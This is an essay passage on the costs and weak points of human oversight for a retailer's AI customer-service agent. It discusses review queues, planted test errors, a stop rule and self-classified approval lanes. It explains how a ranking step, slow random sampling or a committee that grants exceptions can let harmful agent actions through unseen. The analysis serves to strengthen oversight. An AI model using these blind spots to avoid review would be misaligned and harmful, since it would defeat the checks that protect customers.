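The new arrangement is more expensive. Reviewing 100 cases takes 33 hours, the manual requests take 14, and preparing and reviewing the planted cases takes about 13. The total is 19 hours more than before. At £30 an hour, the retailer pays about £22 for each additional harmful action it prevents. This is good value if a typical mistake costs £100 in refunds and lost custom, but not if it costs £5. The retailer would also have to pay for the ranking software and someone to maintain the limits.

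A more serious danger is that the ranking sends the wrong cases to reviewers. Suppose it sends them only six of the 30 remaining harmful requests. The reviewers would stop about four, and about 26 would get through. Even perfect reviewers would let 24 through because they would never see them. This wouldn't trigger the stop rule, since the reviewers would still catch 70% of the errors planted in their own queue. The retailer therefore also has to plant errors before the ranking step and check which ones reach a reviewer.

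Random sampling of the unreviewed actions is too slow to reveal the problem. If the retailer sampled 50 a week for three months, it would find one or two harmful actions if ten of the 4,730 are harmful, and about three if 24 are. That difference is too small to tell the two cases apart. Complaints and reversed transactions would probably give an earlier warning.

BCG's lanes have the same weakness, and because the team that wants its tool approved also answers the questions that determine the lane, it will be tempted to describe a new use as a small extension of an old one. A chatbot that works well for sofa deliveries may give dangerous advice about gas cookers, even though the model and the safeguards are familiar. A company can check for proposals in the wrong lane by sending a random share of the self-service ones to full review.

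Some harm will also be discovered too late to help the person affected. If the reviewers' catch rate fell from 70% to 30% at the start of a four-week test, eight more harmful actions would get through each week, or 32 before the retailer saw the result. The retailer can reverse a wrong refund, but it can't undo giving a woman's new address to a violent former partner. Since no average catch rate makes that acceptable, the retailer should prevent the agent from making such disclosures or have a person check every one, even if mistakes are rare.

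The committee that oversees the stop rule may also become a formality. Its members hear each month that the agent saves money, and they don't know most of the customers it harms. When the catch rate first falls below the threshold, they may decide that the test was unusually hard and grant an exception. If they keep doing this, the rule will have no effect even though everyone has followed the procedure.

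The retailer can make this harder by having the agent's permissions lapse automatically after a failed test. A named director would have to sign a written reason for restoring them and set a date for the next test. That signature could become routine too, but it would leave a short record that outsiders can check. An auditor would only need to compare the dates of the failed tests with the agent's activity on the following days.
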